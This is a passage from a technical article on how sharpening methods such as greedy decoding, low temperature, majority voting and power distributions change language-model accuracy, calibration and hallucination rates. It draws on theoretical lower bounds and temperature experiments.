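| Well-known fact | one at 0.95, one at 0.05 | 0.3 | 90.5% | 95% |
| Unknown birthday | 365 at 1/365 | 8.5 | 0.27% | 0.27% |

Taking the mode removes the most entropy in the birthday example, but it does not improve accuracy there. It helps most with the half-remembered fact, because one answer is clearly the most likely but sampling often returns another. Much milder sharpening would work nearly as well for that fact, since squaring its nine probabilities and rescaling them already raises accuracy to 57%.

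If the model always answers, false answers fall by as many percentage points as accuracy rises, in this case from 62% to 40%. The remaining false answers are harder to spot because they no longer vary between samples. The sharpened output is also no longer calibrated, since the model gives one answer to each question with 100% probability, but only 60% of those answers are right.

When the answer is a single token, greedy decoding finds the mode. For answers at the end of a longer solution, self-consistency estimates it by voting. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how many votes this takes. If the most frequent answer leads the runner-up by a margin $\gamma$ and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible answers, $K$ independent samples return it with probability at least

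$$1 - (|\mathcal{A}| - 1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

For the half-remembered fact, the margin is 0.55, and 40 samples guarantee at least a 98% chance of returning the model's most likely answer. With a margin of 0.02 and the same number of possible answers, the bound requires about 30,000 samples for the same guarantee, although far fewer may be enough in practice. A mistake does little harm when the margin is narrow, because returning a calibrated model's second choice instead of its first lowers expected accuracy by exactly the margin.

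### When a popular error is the mode

On a single question, sampling is right with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, while picking the most likely answer is either always right or always wrong. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia assigns probability 0.6 to Sydney and 0.4 to Canberra. Sampling at temperature 1 is right 40% of the time, sampling at temperature 0.5 is right 31% of the time, and greedy decoding is never right. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the chance that a majority vote returns the correct answer also goes to zero as the number of samples grows.

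The accuracy of voting on a whole benchmark therefore converges to the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this share the modal ceiling. Drawing more samples cannot raise it, because that doesn't change which answer is most likely.

However, sharpening can improve accuracy even when the model is imperfectly calibrated. If $r_i$ is how often answer $i$ is right, moving probability $d$ from answer $j$ to answer $i$ changes accuracy by $d\,(r_i - r_j)$. Sharpening therefore helps as long as answers with higher model probability are right more often, even if the probabilities themselves are very inaccurate. For example, an overconfident model might give 0.9 to one answer and 0.1 to another on questions where the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. Sampling would be right 58% of the time,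 and always choosing the first answer would be right 60% of the time. If the two frequencies were swapped, always choosing the first answer would instead lower accuracy from 42% to 40%.

Without calibration, the 25-point ceiling also disappears. A model might give the correct answer only 20% of the time on every question and still get every question right by voting, if its wrong answers all differ. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) mentions this extreme case, and a milder version appears in real data. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples for each of 500 MATH problems from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, and the vote levelled off at 45%. More than half the samples were correct on only 20% of the problems, so much of the vote's accuracy came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with varied wrong answers.

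It therefore matters whether errors scatter across many answers or cluster on one. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that a confident wrong consensus requires one particular wrong answer to hold most of the probability. In their chart experiments, when the most common answer was wrong, it typically accounted for two thirds to three quarters of all the wrong answers. Arithmetic slips seem more likely to scatter than popular misconceptions, which many people have written down in the same form, but this is a guess about the typical case.

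Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), two small models answered 198 hard science problems. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for the Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the Llama model, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% and 66% of the problems, respectively. Even a calibrated model would behave this way if its most likely answers had probabilities below one half. If it gives one answer a probability of 0.4 and six others 0.1 each, choosing the most likely answer instead of sampling one raises average accuracy from 22% to 40%. The chance of being right rises from 40% to 100% on four questions in ten and falls from 10% to zero on the other six. Losses on most questions are therefore not in themselves evidence of bad calibration, but they do mean that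 a user with one particular hard question is more likely to lose from voting than to gain.

### Adding "I don't know"

An abstention is neither right nor wrong, so calibration doesn't determine how much probability it should have. Sharpening can make abstentions more or less common, depending on how likely "I don't know" is compared with each individual false answer.

Consider two questions that the model has no chance of answering correctly. On the first, "I don't know" has probability 0.4 and twenty wrong answers have 0.03 each. On the second, "I don't know" has probability 0.1, one wrong answer has 0.2, and thirty-five others have 0.02 each. The table shows the share of false answers when the probabilities are raised to a power and rescaled to sum to 1.

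| Power | "I don't know" at 0.4, no strong rival | "I don't know" at 0.1, one rival at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 84% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 94% |
| Mode | 0% | 100% |

Taking the mode eliminates hallucination on the first question, even though the model was more likely to hallucinate than not, and makes it certain on the second. The hallucination rate in the second column also falls before it rises. Mild sharpening shifts probability from the thirty-five unlikely answers to both the abstention and the leading wrong answer, but stronger sharpening shifts it from the abstention to the leading wrong answer. An experiment that tried only one setting could therefore show either an increase or a decrease in hallucination.

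Accuracy is zero throughout the table, so a benchmark that counts only correct answers would show no change. Accuracy can also fall along with false answers. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.4, the correct answer 0.3, and three wrong answers 0.1 each, taking the mode lowers both false and correct answers from 30% to zero.

The most likely text also depends on how many ways an answer can be phrased. If the first model spreads its 0.4 probability of abstaining evenly over twenty phrasings, such as "I'm not sure" and "I don't have that information", each has a probability of only 0.02. Every wrong answer at 0.03 is then more likely than any single phrasing of an abstention, and a method that selects the most likely text will hallucinate every time.

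### Likely answers and likely responses

The guarantee for calibrated models applies to final answers, but greedy decoding, beam search and the power distribution all use the probabilities of text. In the earlier example, the model gives probability 0.4 to a single response (a complete piece of text) with answer A, and 0.2 to each of three wordings of answer B. If the model is calibrated over answers, A is right on 40% of such questions and B on 60%.

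| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 52% |
| Most likely answer (voting, in the limit) | 60% |
| Power distribution over responses, α = 2 | 49% |
| Most likely response | 40% |

Even a perfectly calibrated model can therefore lose accuracy when a decoding method sharpens the wrong distribution.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found a related problem in practice. When they replaced the ordinary samples in an eight-sample vote with samples from a power-distribution method (exponent 4), accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. In a representative case, the power distribution made correct responses more common but boosted the strongest wrong answer even more. This shrank the correct answer's lead, so a vote over many samples can be more likely to be wrong even though a single sample is more likely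 to be right.

Yang and colleagues also point out that the same exponent can affect questions very differently. If two responses differ by 1 in natural-log probability, an exponent of 4 raises the ratio of their probabilities from 2.7 to about 55. If they differ by 10, the ratio rises to more than $10^{17}$. An exponent that sharpens the distribution only slightly on one question may therefore put nearly all the probability on a single response to another. For exponents just above 1, they prove that the distance between the new distribution and the original grows with the variance of the responses' log-probabilities. They propose scoring each response by its rank among responses to the same question and limiting the extra weight that the top ones can get.

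### Why length matters

A long solution gives a model many opportunities to go wrong. Suppose that each step has a 0.2% chance of a derailing token, one that ruins the rest of the solution, and that the steps are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ steps is $0.998^n$:

$$0.998^{200} \approx 0.67, \qquad 0.998^{5} \approx 0.99$$

Suppose each step has a 1 in 500 chance of derailing the answer, and one good option has the remaining 99.8%. A third of 200-step chains then fail, but only 1% of 5-step answers do. Temperature 0.5 cuts the chance of derailing at each step to about 1 in 250,000, so 99.9% of the long chains succeed. Sharpening therefore raises the success rate by 33 percentage points on the long chains and by at most 1 point on the short answers.

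The 33-point gain exceeds the 25-point ceiling because this model isn't calibrated over final answers. It gives its most likely answer only 67% of the time, but that answer is always correct, so the model is underconfident and its errors come only from sampling. Sharpening helps most in this situation, which seems more likely to arise in long calculations than in short statements of fact, such as a birthday, where nearly all the uncertainty is about the fact itself.

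The calculation probably overstates the benefit for real models, which sometimes correct their own mistakes. It also assumes that the derailing option is always unlikely. Karan and Du describe pivotal tokens, a few choices in a solution that largely decide whether it is correct. If the 200-step chain includes one such choice and the model gives the wrong option a 60% probability and the right one 40%, sampling succeeds about 27% of the time and greedy decoding always fails. The power distribution could help in this case if the right option leads to a few likely responses and the wrong one leads to many unlikely ones.

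In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove that a reasoning step can lower the entropy of a model's predicted answer, making the model more certain, without making the correct answer more probable. They therefore assume that steps that lower this entropy also raise the log-probability of a correct answer on average.

To see when something like this holds, they sampled reasoning traces from 16 models and measured whether entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer (minus the log of its probability) fell together. A positive correlation means that a model becomes more certain and more correct at the same time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the correlation was −0.32 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for the version trained to follow instructions. But the base version of Qwen2.5-14B already had a correlation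 of 0.78. On algebra problems from MATH, several models had negative correlations, including −0.77 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model whose correlation on GSM8K was 0.80. The paper attributes such reversals to problems that are too hard for the model, which is slightly puzzling for a model trained specifically to reason. These are also correlations in ordinary samples, so they don't show that forcing entropy down would make the answers better.

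### The sharpening mechanism

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) develop the most detailed theory of sharpening whole responses. They argue that a model can improve using only its own outputs, even though no procedure can create information the model lacks, because some of its knowledge is hard to extract. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model and prompt. Ordinary decoding may therefore miss responses to which the model assigns high probability.

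They define sharpening as any process that tilts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, a score calculated from the model alone. The score could be a vote among answers or the model's own judgement of a response, but the main theorems use the log-probability of the whole response. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be the original model, $\hat\pi$ the sharpened one, and $y^\star(x)$ the most probable response to prompt $x$ under the original model. The sharpened model is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if

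$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^\star(x) \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

For instance, if $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it must return the original model's most probable response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. Talwar and colleagues note that this target is the limit of the power distribution as the exponent goes to infinity.

Huang and colleagues treat greedy decoding, low temperature and beam search as rough ways of sharpening, and they prove that greedy decoding always finds a response whose probability is above one half. Every opening of such a response also has a probability above one half, so its next token is always more likely than all the alternatives combined. If the most likely response has a probability of one half or less, greedy decoding can miss it. Long responses rarely have a probability above one half. A 500-token response in which every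 token has a probability of 0.99 has a total probability of under 1%.

Sampling can still find such a response, at a cost that depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the original model already gives to its most likely response. The coverage coefficient averages the reciprocal of this probability over prompts:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

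If the most likely response has a probability of 0.01 for every prompt, the coefficient is 100. It takes 100 samples on average to see that response once, and about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Because the coefficient averages reciprocals, a few prompts with very poor coverage can dominate it. In the worst case, it grows exponentially with the length of the response.

The main guarantees concern training a model to be sharp, so that users don't pay for the search on every question. One method samples many responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable and fine-tunes the model on them. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of samples $m$ that is enough for this method is

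$$m \approx \frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi|}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models that training could produce. A matching lower bound shows that, for a fixed $\delta$, no method that relies only on samples of this kind and their probabilities can do much better in the worst case. A method that chooses the number of samples separately for each prompt can improve the dependence on $\epsilon$, and reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage. The second result needs extra conditions, including a clear gap between the most likely response and the next.

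Coverage determines whether a method can find the most likely response, but none of these theorems establishes that this response is correct. Suppose a model that doesn't know the birthday gives one date a very slight lead over the other 364. About 1,100 samples would have a 95% chance of including that date. A fully sharpened model would return it every time and still be right only about 0.27% of the time.

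Huang and colleagues call it a "tacit assumption" that the most likely response is a useful form of hidden knowledge, and they test it on mathematics, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions. In every combination of model and task they examined, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Picking the most likely of many samples still lowered accuracy in some cases, either because the model was poor at the task or because the method favoured short responses that left out the reasoning, as with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. None of the tasks required a model to recall an obscure fact without options to choose from, so the evidence for the assumption comes mostly from the kind of task where it is most plausible.

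*The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) turns the assumption that likelier answers are more accurate into an explicit condition. It seeks the decoding rule that maximizes the chance of success while keeping a minimum amount of entropy and not straying too far from what is plausible under the model. In general, the best rule depends on how likely each partial response is to end in success, which a model's token probabilities don't provide. This information isn't needed if success increases linearly with a response's average log-probability per token. The best rule then samples whole responses in proportion to their original probability raised to a power, which is set by the required entropy. Ordinary temperature sampling comes close to this rule when the choice of token makes little difference to what can follow. The slope of the linear relationship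 must be positive, so the method first estimates it from responses already graded as right or wrong.

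## What lower bounds on hallucination imply for decoding

A calibrated model's most probable answer is also the one most likely to be correct. But Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must make false statements at a certain minimum rate if many of the facts in its training data appear only once, even if the data contain no errors. Sharpening makes a model's output less calibrated, so the theorem no longer guarantees any hallucinations. Sharpening can reduce hallucination in text written without a prompt, but false answers to a question about an obscure person may be just as common as before.

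### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala consider an idealised case in which a model learns from $n$ documents, each with at most one fact and no errors, and then writes its own documents without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule determines them, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Sentences like this are common in ordinary text, so a good predictor of text should give them some probability, but a sentence like this that a model makes up is almost certain to be false.

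For any training method, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$h \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

where $h$ is the probability that the model generates a false statement.

The monofact rate, $\widehat{MF}$, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by $n$. If ten documents state the facts A, A, A, B, B, C, C, D, E and F, three facts appear once, so the rate is 30%. This rate is the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that a new document states a fact missing from the training data. If we hide one of the ten documents at random, there is a 30% chance that it states D, E or F, the only facts that would then be missing from the other nine. A new document comes from the same source as the hidden one, so its chance of stating a fact missing from the training data is also roughly 30%.

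$\text{Mis}$ measures miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation groups statements to which the model assigns about equal probability, then gives each statement its group's average frequency in real text. $\text{Mis}$ is the largest gap, over all sets of statements, between the model's total probability for the set and the sum of these averages for the statements in it.

The last two terms are usually small. There are at least $e^s$ false statements for every true one, and that ratio is very large for many kinds of fact. At 99% confidence, the final term is about $6.2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.6 percentage points for a million documents.

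The proof starts from the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the facts in future text will be new, a calibrated model must give unseen statements about 20% of its probability in total. But nothing in the training data distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, and there are far more falsehoods, so nearly all of that 20% goes to them. A model that only repeated its training documents would never hallucinate, but its miscalibration would be at least the share of facts it had missed.

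This argument doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a model that has learned the rule can recognise 17 < 252395 as true without having seen it before. It also doesn't explain invented references, because most articles appear in training data many times rather than once, on CVs, institutional pages and publication indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause those errors.

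### Generating answers and judging them

The 2025 preprint from OpenAI generalises the result by comparing generation with an easier task, which is judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the texts in this test are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can take the test: it labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible errors. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid texts, Corollary 1 of the preprint is

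$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of generated texts that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of "is it valid?" questions that the model gets wrong. The calibration term $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

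The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. An error that the model wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it counts at least twice as much in generation. The model can also wrongly reject valid texts. If those texts make up a large share of the training distribution, a calibrated model must give a similar share of its probability to texts below the threshold. The valid texts below the threshold can have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, and errors get the rest.

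The version with prompts has the same form:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta$$

The sets $\mathcal{V}_c$ and $\mathcal{E}_c$ contain the valid and erroneous responses to prompt $c$, and the threshold becomes $1/\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|$. If the prompt asks for a person's birthday, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are erroneous.

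From this, the preprint derives a bound for arbitrary facts that allows for abstention. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. If every question has at least $m$ possible wrong answers, then with 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

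If a model is trained on a billion examples of birthdays, and 20% of them give a birthday that appears only once in the data (a singleton rate of 20%), a perfectly calibrated model must give false answers at least about 19% of the time. Adding "I don't know" examples to the training data doesn't remove the problem as long as these singletons remain.

Pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the texts above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the training loss. Later training often increases $\delta$. For example, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound may therefore already be weak for many chat models before anyone changes the temperature.

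### What sharpening does to the bounds

Kalai and Vempala describe a simple model that nearly attains their lower bound. It divides a total probability equal to the monofact rate, $\widehat{MF}$, evenly among unseen statements and the remaining probability evenly among the facts it has seen. Suppose the monofact rate is 20%, and there are a million seen facts and a trillion unseen statements. Each seen fact then has a probability of $8 \times 10^{-7}$, and each unseen statement has a probability of $2 \times 10^{-13}$. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one cuts the hallucination rate from 20% to about one in 16 million, but leaves the model badly calibrated.

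Suppose a user asks for a birthday that isn't in the training data, and the model can't answer "I don't know." If all 365 dates are equally likely, sampling and greedy decoding are both wrong 99.7% of the time.

| | No prompt, plain sampling | No prompt, squared | Unknown birthday, plain sampling | Unknown birthday, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 20% | almost 0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
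| Calibration term | 0% | 20% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Lower bound | 20% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

Greedy decoding reduces the lower bound for the birthday example to zero without making false answers rarer. Sharpening therefore weakens the bound, but this is no evidence that it reduces hallucination, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with any error rate.

The preprint also has a theorem without a calibration term, for questions with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain. If there are at least $C$ choices, then for some threshold

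$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$$

The lower bound holds for any distribution over responses, including one that a decoding method has sharpened. For unknown birthdays, the bound on the error rate is 99.7% with both sampling and greedy decoding. The bound also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't use an earlier "She" or "He" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". It must get at least half of these sentences wrong, however much decoding sharpens its probabilities.

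When a model can abstain, greedy decoding can make it abstain far more often than sampling does. In the preprint's matching example, a calibrated model abstains on an unseen question as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks a date uniformly. If the training text abstains only 1% of the time, "I don't know" has a probability of 0.01 and each date has 0.0027, so greedy decoding always abstains. However, it can pick a date instead if the model favours one date or splits the probability of abstaining across many ways of saying "I don't know", as in the earlier worked cases.

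Kalai and Vempala point out that a prompt can make hallucination unnecessary or hard to avoid. A model doesn't need to supply facts that the prompt already contains. But a prompt such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named..." may have no true continuation, in which case favouring likely continuations only selects the most plausible made-up names.

### Validity and breadth

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask directly whether a model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. In Kalai and Vempala's setting without prompts, they find that it can do so only by giving up "innovation", their name for putting probability on statements that are not in the training data. Let $g(U)$ be the total probability of these unseen statements under the model, $|U|$ their number, and $K$ the largest possible number of true statements. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

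$$h \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

This bound has no calibration term, so it also applies to sharpened output. With two million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, at least 99.98% of the probability on unseen statements is on false ones, at 99% confidence. Sharpening therefore reduces hallucination in this setting only by moving probability from unseen statements to seen ones.

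Concentrating probability on one unseen statement doesn't reduce hallucination. Most unseen statements are false, because falsehoods outnumber truths, and nothing in the training data marks the true ones. A model that puts all its probability on one unseen statement is therefore very probably wrong, just as it would mostly be wrong if it spread its probability over many. Greedy decoding concentrates probability in this way when it picks a single date for a birthday the model doesn't know.

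Researchers have found a similar trade-off in a more abstract setting. As Das and Srivastava summarise it, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a program that sees only valid strings from an unknown language, with no feedback on errors, can eventually generate new strings that are all valid, even though identifying the language from such examples is impossible. But according to the OpenAI preprint, this work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either generate invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

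Sharpening trades breadth for validity in much the same way when a model can choose what to write about. For example, a model asked for "an interesting fact" can stick to well-known ones, but it will repeat itself. When the question is about one person's birthday, however, only one date is correct, and giving up variety doesn't help the model find it.

### Experiments with deliberate miscalibration

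Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether deliberately making a model less calibrated reduces hallucination. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, sampled with replacement, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They set the monofact rate by changing how often records repeated. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound permits this lower hallucination rate because miscalibration also rose.

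They then "upweighted" some training records, adding one extra count for every pair of neighbouring items in them. Upweighting 312 of the 5,000 records in a corpus, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases while increasing miscalibration. Upweighting every record had no effect, because the extra counts cancelled out when the model converted counts into probabilities.

In the second set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned small transformer models on 10,000 synthetic biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, college and employer. They sampled training sets from these biographies with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. In one run with T5-small at a monofact rate of 27.65%, they trained normally for the first two thirds and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

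This reduction was in biographies that the model generated freely. Miao and Kearns also measured prompted recall, which is whether the model's most likely completion of a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is" was correct. After the intervention, the error rate on these prompts stayed roughly the same, whereas it kept falling slowly in the run without upweighting. The model thus made fewer false statements when it could choose the subject, but it didn't get better at answering questions about a particular person. This fits the idea that concentrating probability on familiar facts helps mainly when a model is free to stick to them.

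The timing of the upweighting had opposite effects in the T5 and GPT-2 models. Late upweighting reduced hallucination in T5-small and T5-large but increased it in GPT2-medium and GPT2-large, where early upweighting reduced it by 8–10%. Upweighting both early and late gave little or no benefit in any of the models. Most current chatbots are decoder-only models like GPT-2, so the 40% figure for T5-small is a poor guide to the effect on them. The reversal also shows that whether miscalibration helps depends on which statements gain probability.

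Upweighting changes a model's weights through training, not its decoding. Miao and Kearns think it works by making the model less likely to sample from the uncertain part of its distribution. Sharpening also does this, but they didn't test whether a lower temperature would have the same effect.

### How far the bounds apply

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the claim, sometimes made, that these theorems prove hallucination is inevitable. The OpenAI preprint limits the claim of inevitability to base models, which have had only pretraining. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid errors entirely by answering only the questions those cover and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues conclude that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated.

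Good prediction doesn't require hallucination either. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves normally. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its average loss is at most 6.6 bits per document higher, a small increase for a long document. Such a model would be useless, but the example shows that the bound depends on calibration, not on low loss alone.

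The assumptions are also open to question. The theorems without prompts treat unseen statements as equally likely to be true, but a model can learn people's habits, such as eating the same lunch every day. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that documents with several facts might reduce the minimum hallucination rate. They also acknowledge that their kind of calibration, which concerns pieces of information rather than tokens, is intractable to measure for many models. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) maintains that users of such theorems must check that the conditions hold for their model and query.

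If unseen statements are equally likely to be true but may differ in how often they occur, Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes vacuous once the number of training documents exceeds roughly $|U|/K$. Das and Srivastava replace it with a bound that doesn't depend on the number of documents but divides the share of missing facts by $K+1$. With two million facts and 20% missing, the new lower bound on the hallucination rate is only about one in ten million.

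Das and Srivastava's bound based on innovation is much stronger, but it counts as hallucination anything that the source of the training data would never contain, even if it is true. They found that innovation and hallucination rates rose together in simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. However, a "hallucination" there was a text that didn't read like a review, so the result is weak evidence about factual recall. They leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

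### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain where the bounds predict hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage abstaining because accuracy scores reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in their preprint gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit.

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above $t$, then a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs

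$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 75% gives a penalty of 3. In tests that stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, reversing their order on ordinary accuracy.

The scoring rule can also change which decoding method looks better. Suppose a new method guesses 100 unknown birthdays where the old method abstained. On an accuracy benchmark, the expected score rises by about 0.3 points. With a penalty of 3 points per error, it falls by about 299.

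## Experiments that change only the temperature, without source documents

Published sources disagree about whether lowering the temperature reduces hallucination. According to the survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), low temperatures make hallucination worse, because the model becomes more likely to give wrong facts confidently. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends lowering the temperature to keep out improbable and possibly nonsensical tokens. Huang and colleagues also link randomness in decoding to a higher risk of hallucination. Both effects are possible in theory, since lowering the temperature helps when the most likely answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. In experiments that keep the model and the prompt fixed, however, average error rates hardly change between temperatures of 0 and 1.

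### Multiple-choice exams

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested the advice on temperature in prompting guides because the guides rarely cite evidence for it. They drew questions from ten problem sets covering science, mathematics, medicine, law, logic and English, taking 10 from each set for a small exam and 100 from each for a large one. They ran nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 2, on the small exam at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with ten attempts at every question. They also ran GPT-3.5 on the large exam, and on the small exam with five different prompts.

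Accuracy stayed roughly level throughout. For GPT-3.5 on the large exam, a Kruskal–Wallis test (which checks whether some groups of scores tend to be higher than others) gave p = 0.40, meaning that differences at least this large would occur about 40% of the time if temperature had no effect. On the small exam, the p-values for eight of the nine models were between 0.69 and 0.998. The ninth, Llama 2 7B, had a p-value of 0.07, but it did no better than random guessing, and 39% of its answers were in the wrong format.

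These p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The questions were the same at every temperature, but the Kruskal–Wallis test treats the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, so differences in question difficulty count as noise. If a model gets about 60% of questions right and nearly always gives the same answer to each, its scores at two temperatures would have to differ by about 14 percentage points on a 100-question exam, or about 4 points on 1,000 questions, for an unpaired test to detect the difference. The study therefore makes large effects unlikely, but it could easily have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points.

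Two of the ten problem sets did show significant differences for GPT-3.5: analytical reasoning from the law school admission test (p < 0.001) and SAT mathematics (p = 0.019). Across ten tests, a single p-value as low as 0.019 would not be very surprising, but the first result is hard to explain by chance. A follow-up test traced both differences to temperature 0, where GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right on all ten attempts or on none. Its scores on individual questions changed a lot between temperatures, but its average scores remained similar.

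### What a level average can hide

Suppose an exam has ten questions with two plausible answers each. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 70% on five questions and 30% on the other five. Sampling at temperature 1 gets half the questions right on average. Greedy decoding also gets half right, because it always answers the first five correctly and the other five incorrectly. Repeating the exam would usually produce different answers with sampling but the same answers with greedy decoding.

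A null result like this therefore means either that the gains and losses from changing the temperature cancelled out or that there was little to gain or lose. The model in the example is overconfident, since it assigns 70% probability to its preferred answer but is right only half the time. A calibrated model with the same probabilities would have improved from 58% to 70% accuracy.

Temperature had little effect on accuracy in Renze and Guven's data, and a large part of the reason seems to be that there was little to gain from lowering it. Scores for individual questions clustered around 0% and 100%, so even when sampling, the models mostly answered a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. A temperature below 1 can't change much when one answer already has nearly all the probability.

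Multiple-choice questions also hide the errors most relevant to hallucination. A model that would invent a function for an obscure protein can't do so if it has to choose from a list. An exam like this can show whether temperature affects how a model chooses between given answers, but not whether it affects how often the model makes things up.

Renze and Guven recommend a temperature of 0 for problem solving because it makes results reproducible without reducing accuracy. This makes sense for benchmarks, but less so for questions about obscure facts, where getting the same false answer every time is no improvement. Temperature also affects methods that detect errors by comparing samples.

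### Older models writing free text

*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared decoding methods on free-form answers to 1,000 questions from its benchmark HaluEval 2.0, with about 200 questions in each of five domains. GPT-4 split each answer into factual statements and judged whether each was true. Its judgements matched human labels about 92% to 95% of the time. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one false statement.

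| Model and method | Biomedicine | Finance | Science | Education | Open domain | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, greedy | 69.1 | 69.4 | 49.3 | 71.5 | 77.4 | 67.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, top-p (p = 0.5) | 79.7 | 63.4 | 50.2 | 61.5 | 74.9 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, top-k (k = 20) | 76.3 | 59.4 | 50.2 | 64.0 | 72.3 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, beam search (5 beams) | 73.1 | 59.5 | 47.0 | 63.4 | 73.8 | 63.4 |
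| ChatGPT, greedy | 48.8 | 46.8 | 24.1 | 53.4 | 59.8 | 46.6 |
| ChatGPT, top-p (p = 0.5) | 49.5 | 44.2 | 24.6 | 47.2 | 59.9 | 45.1 |
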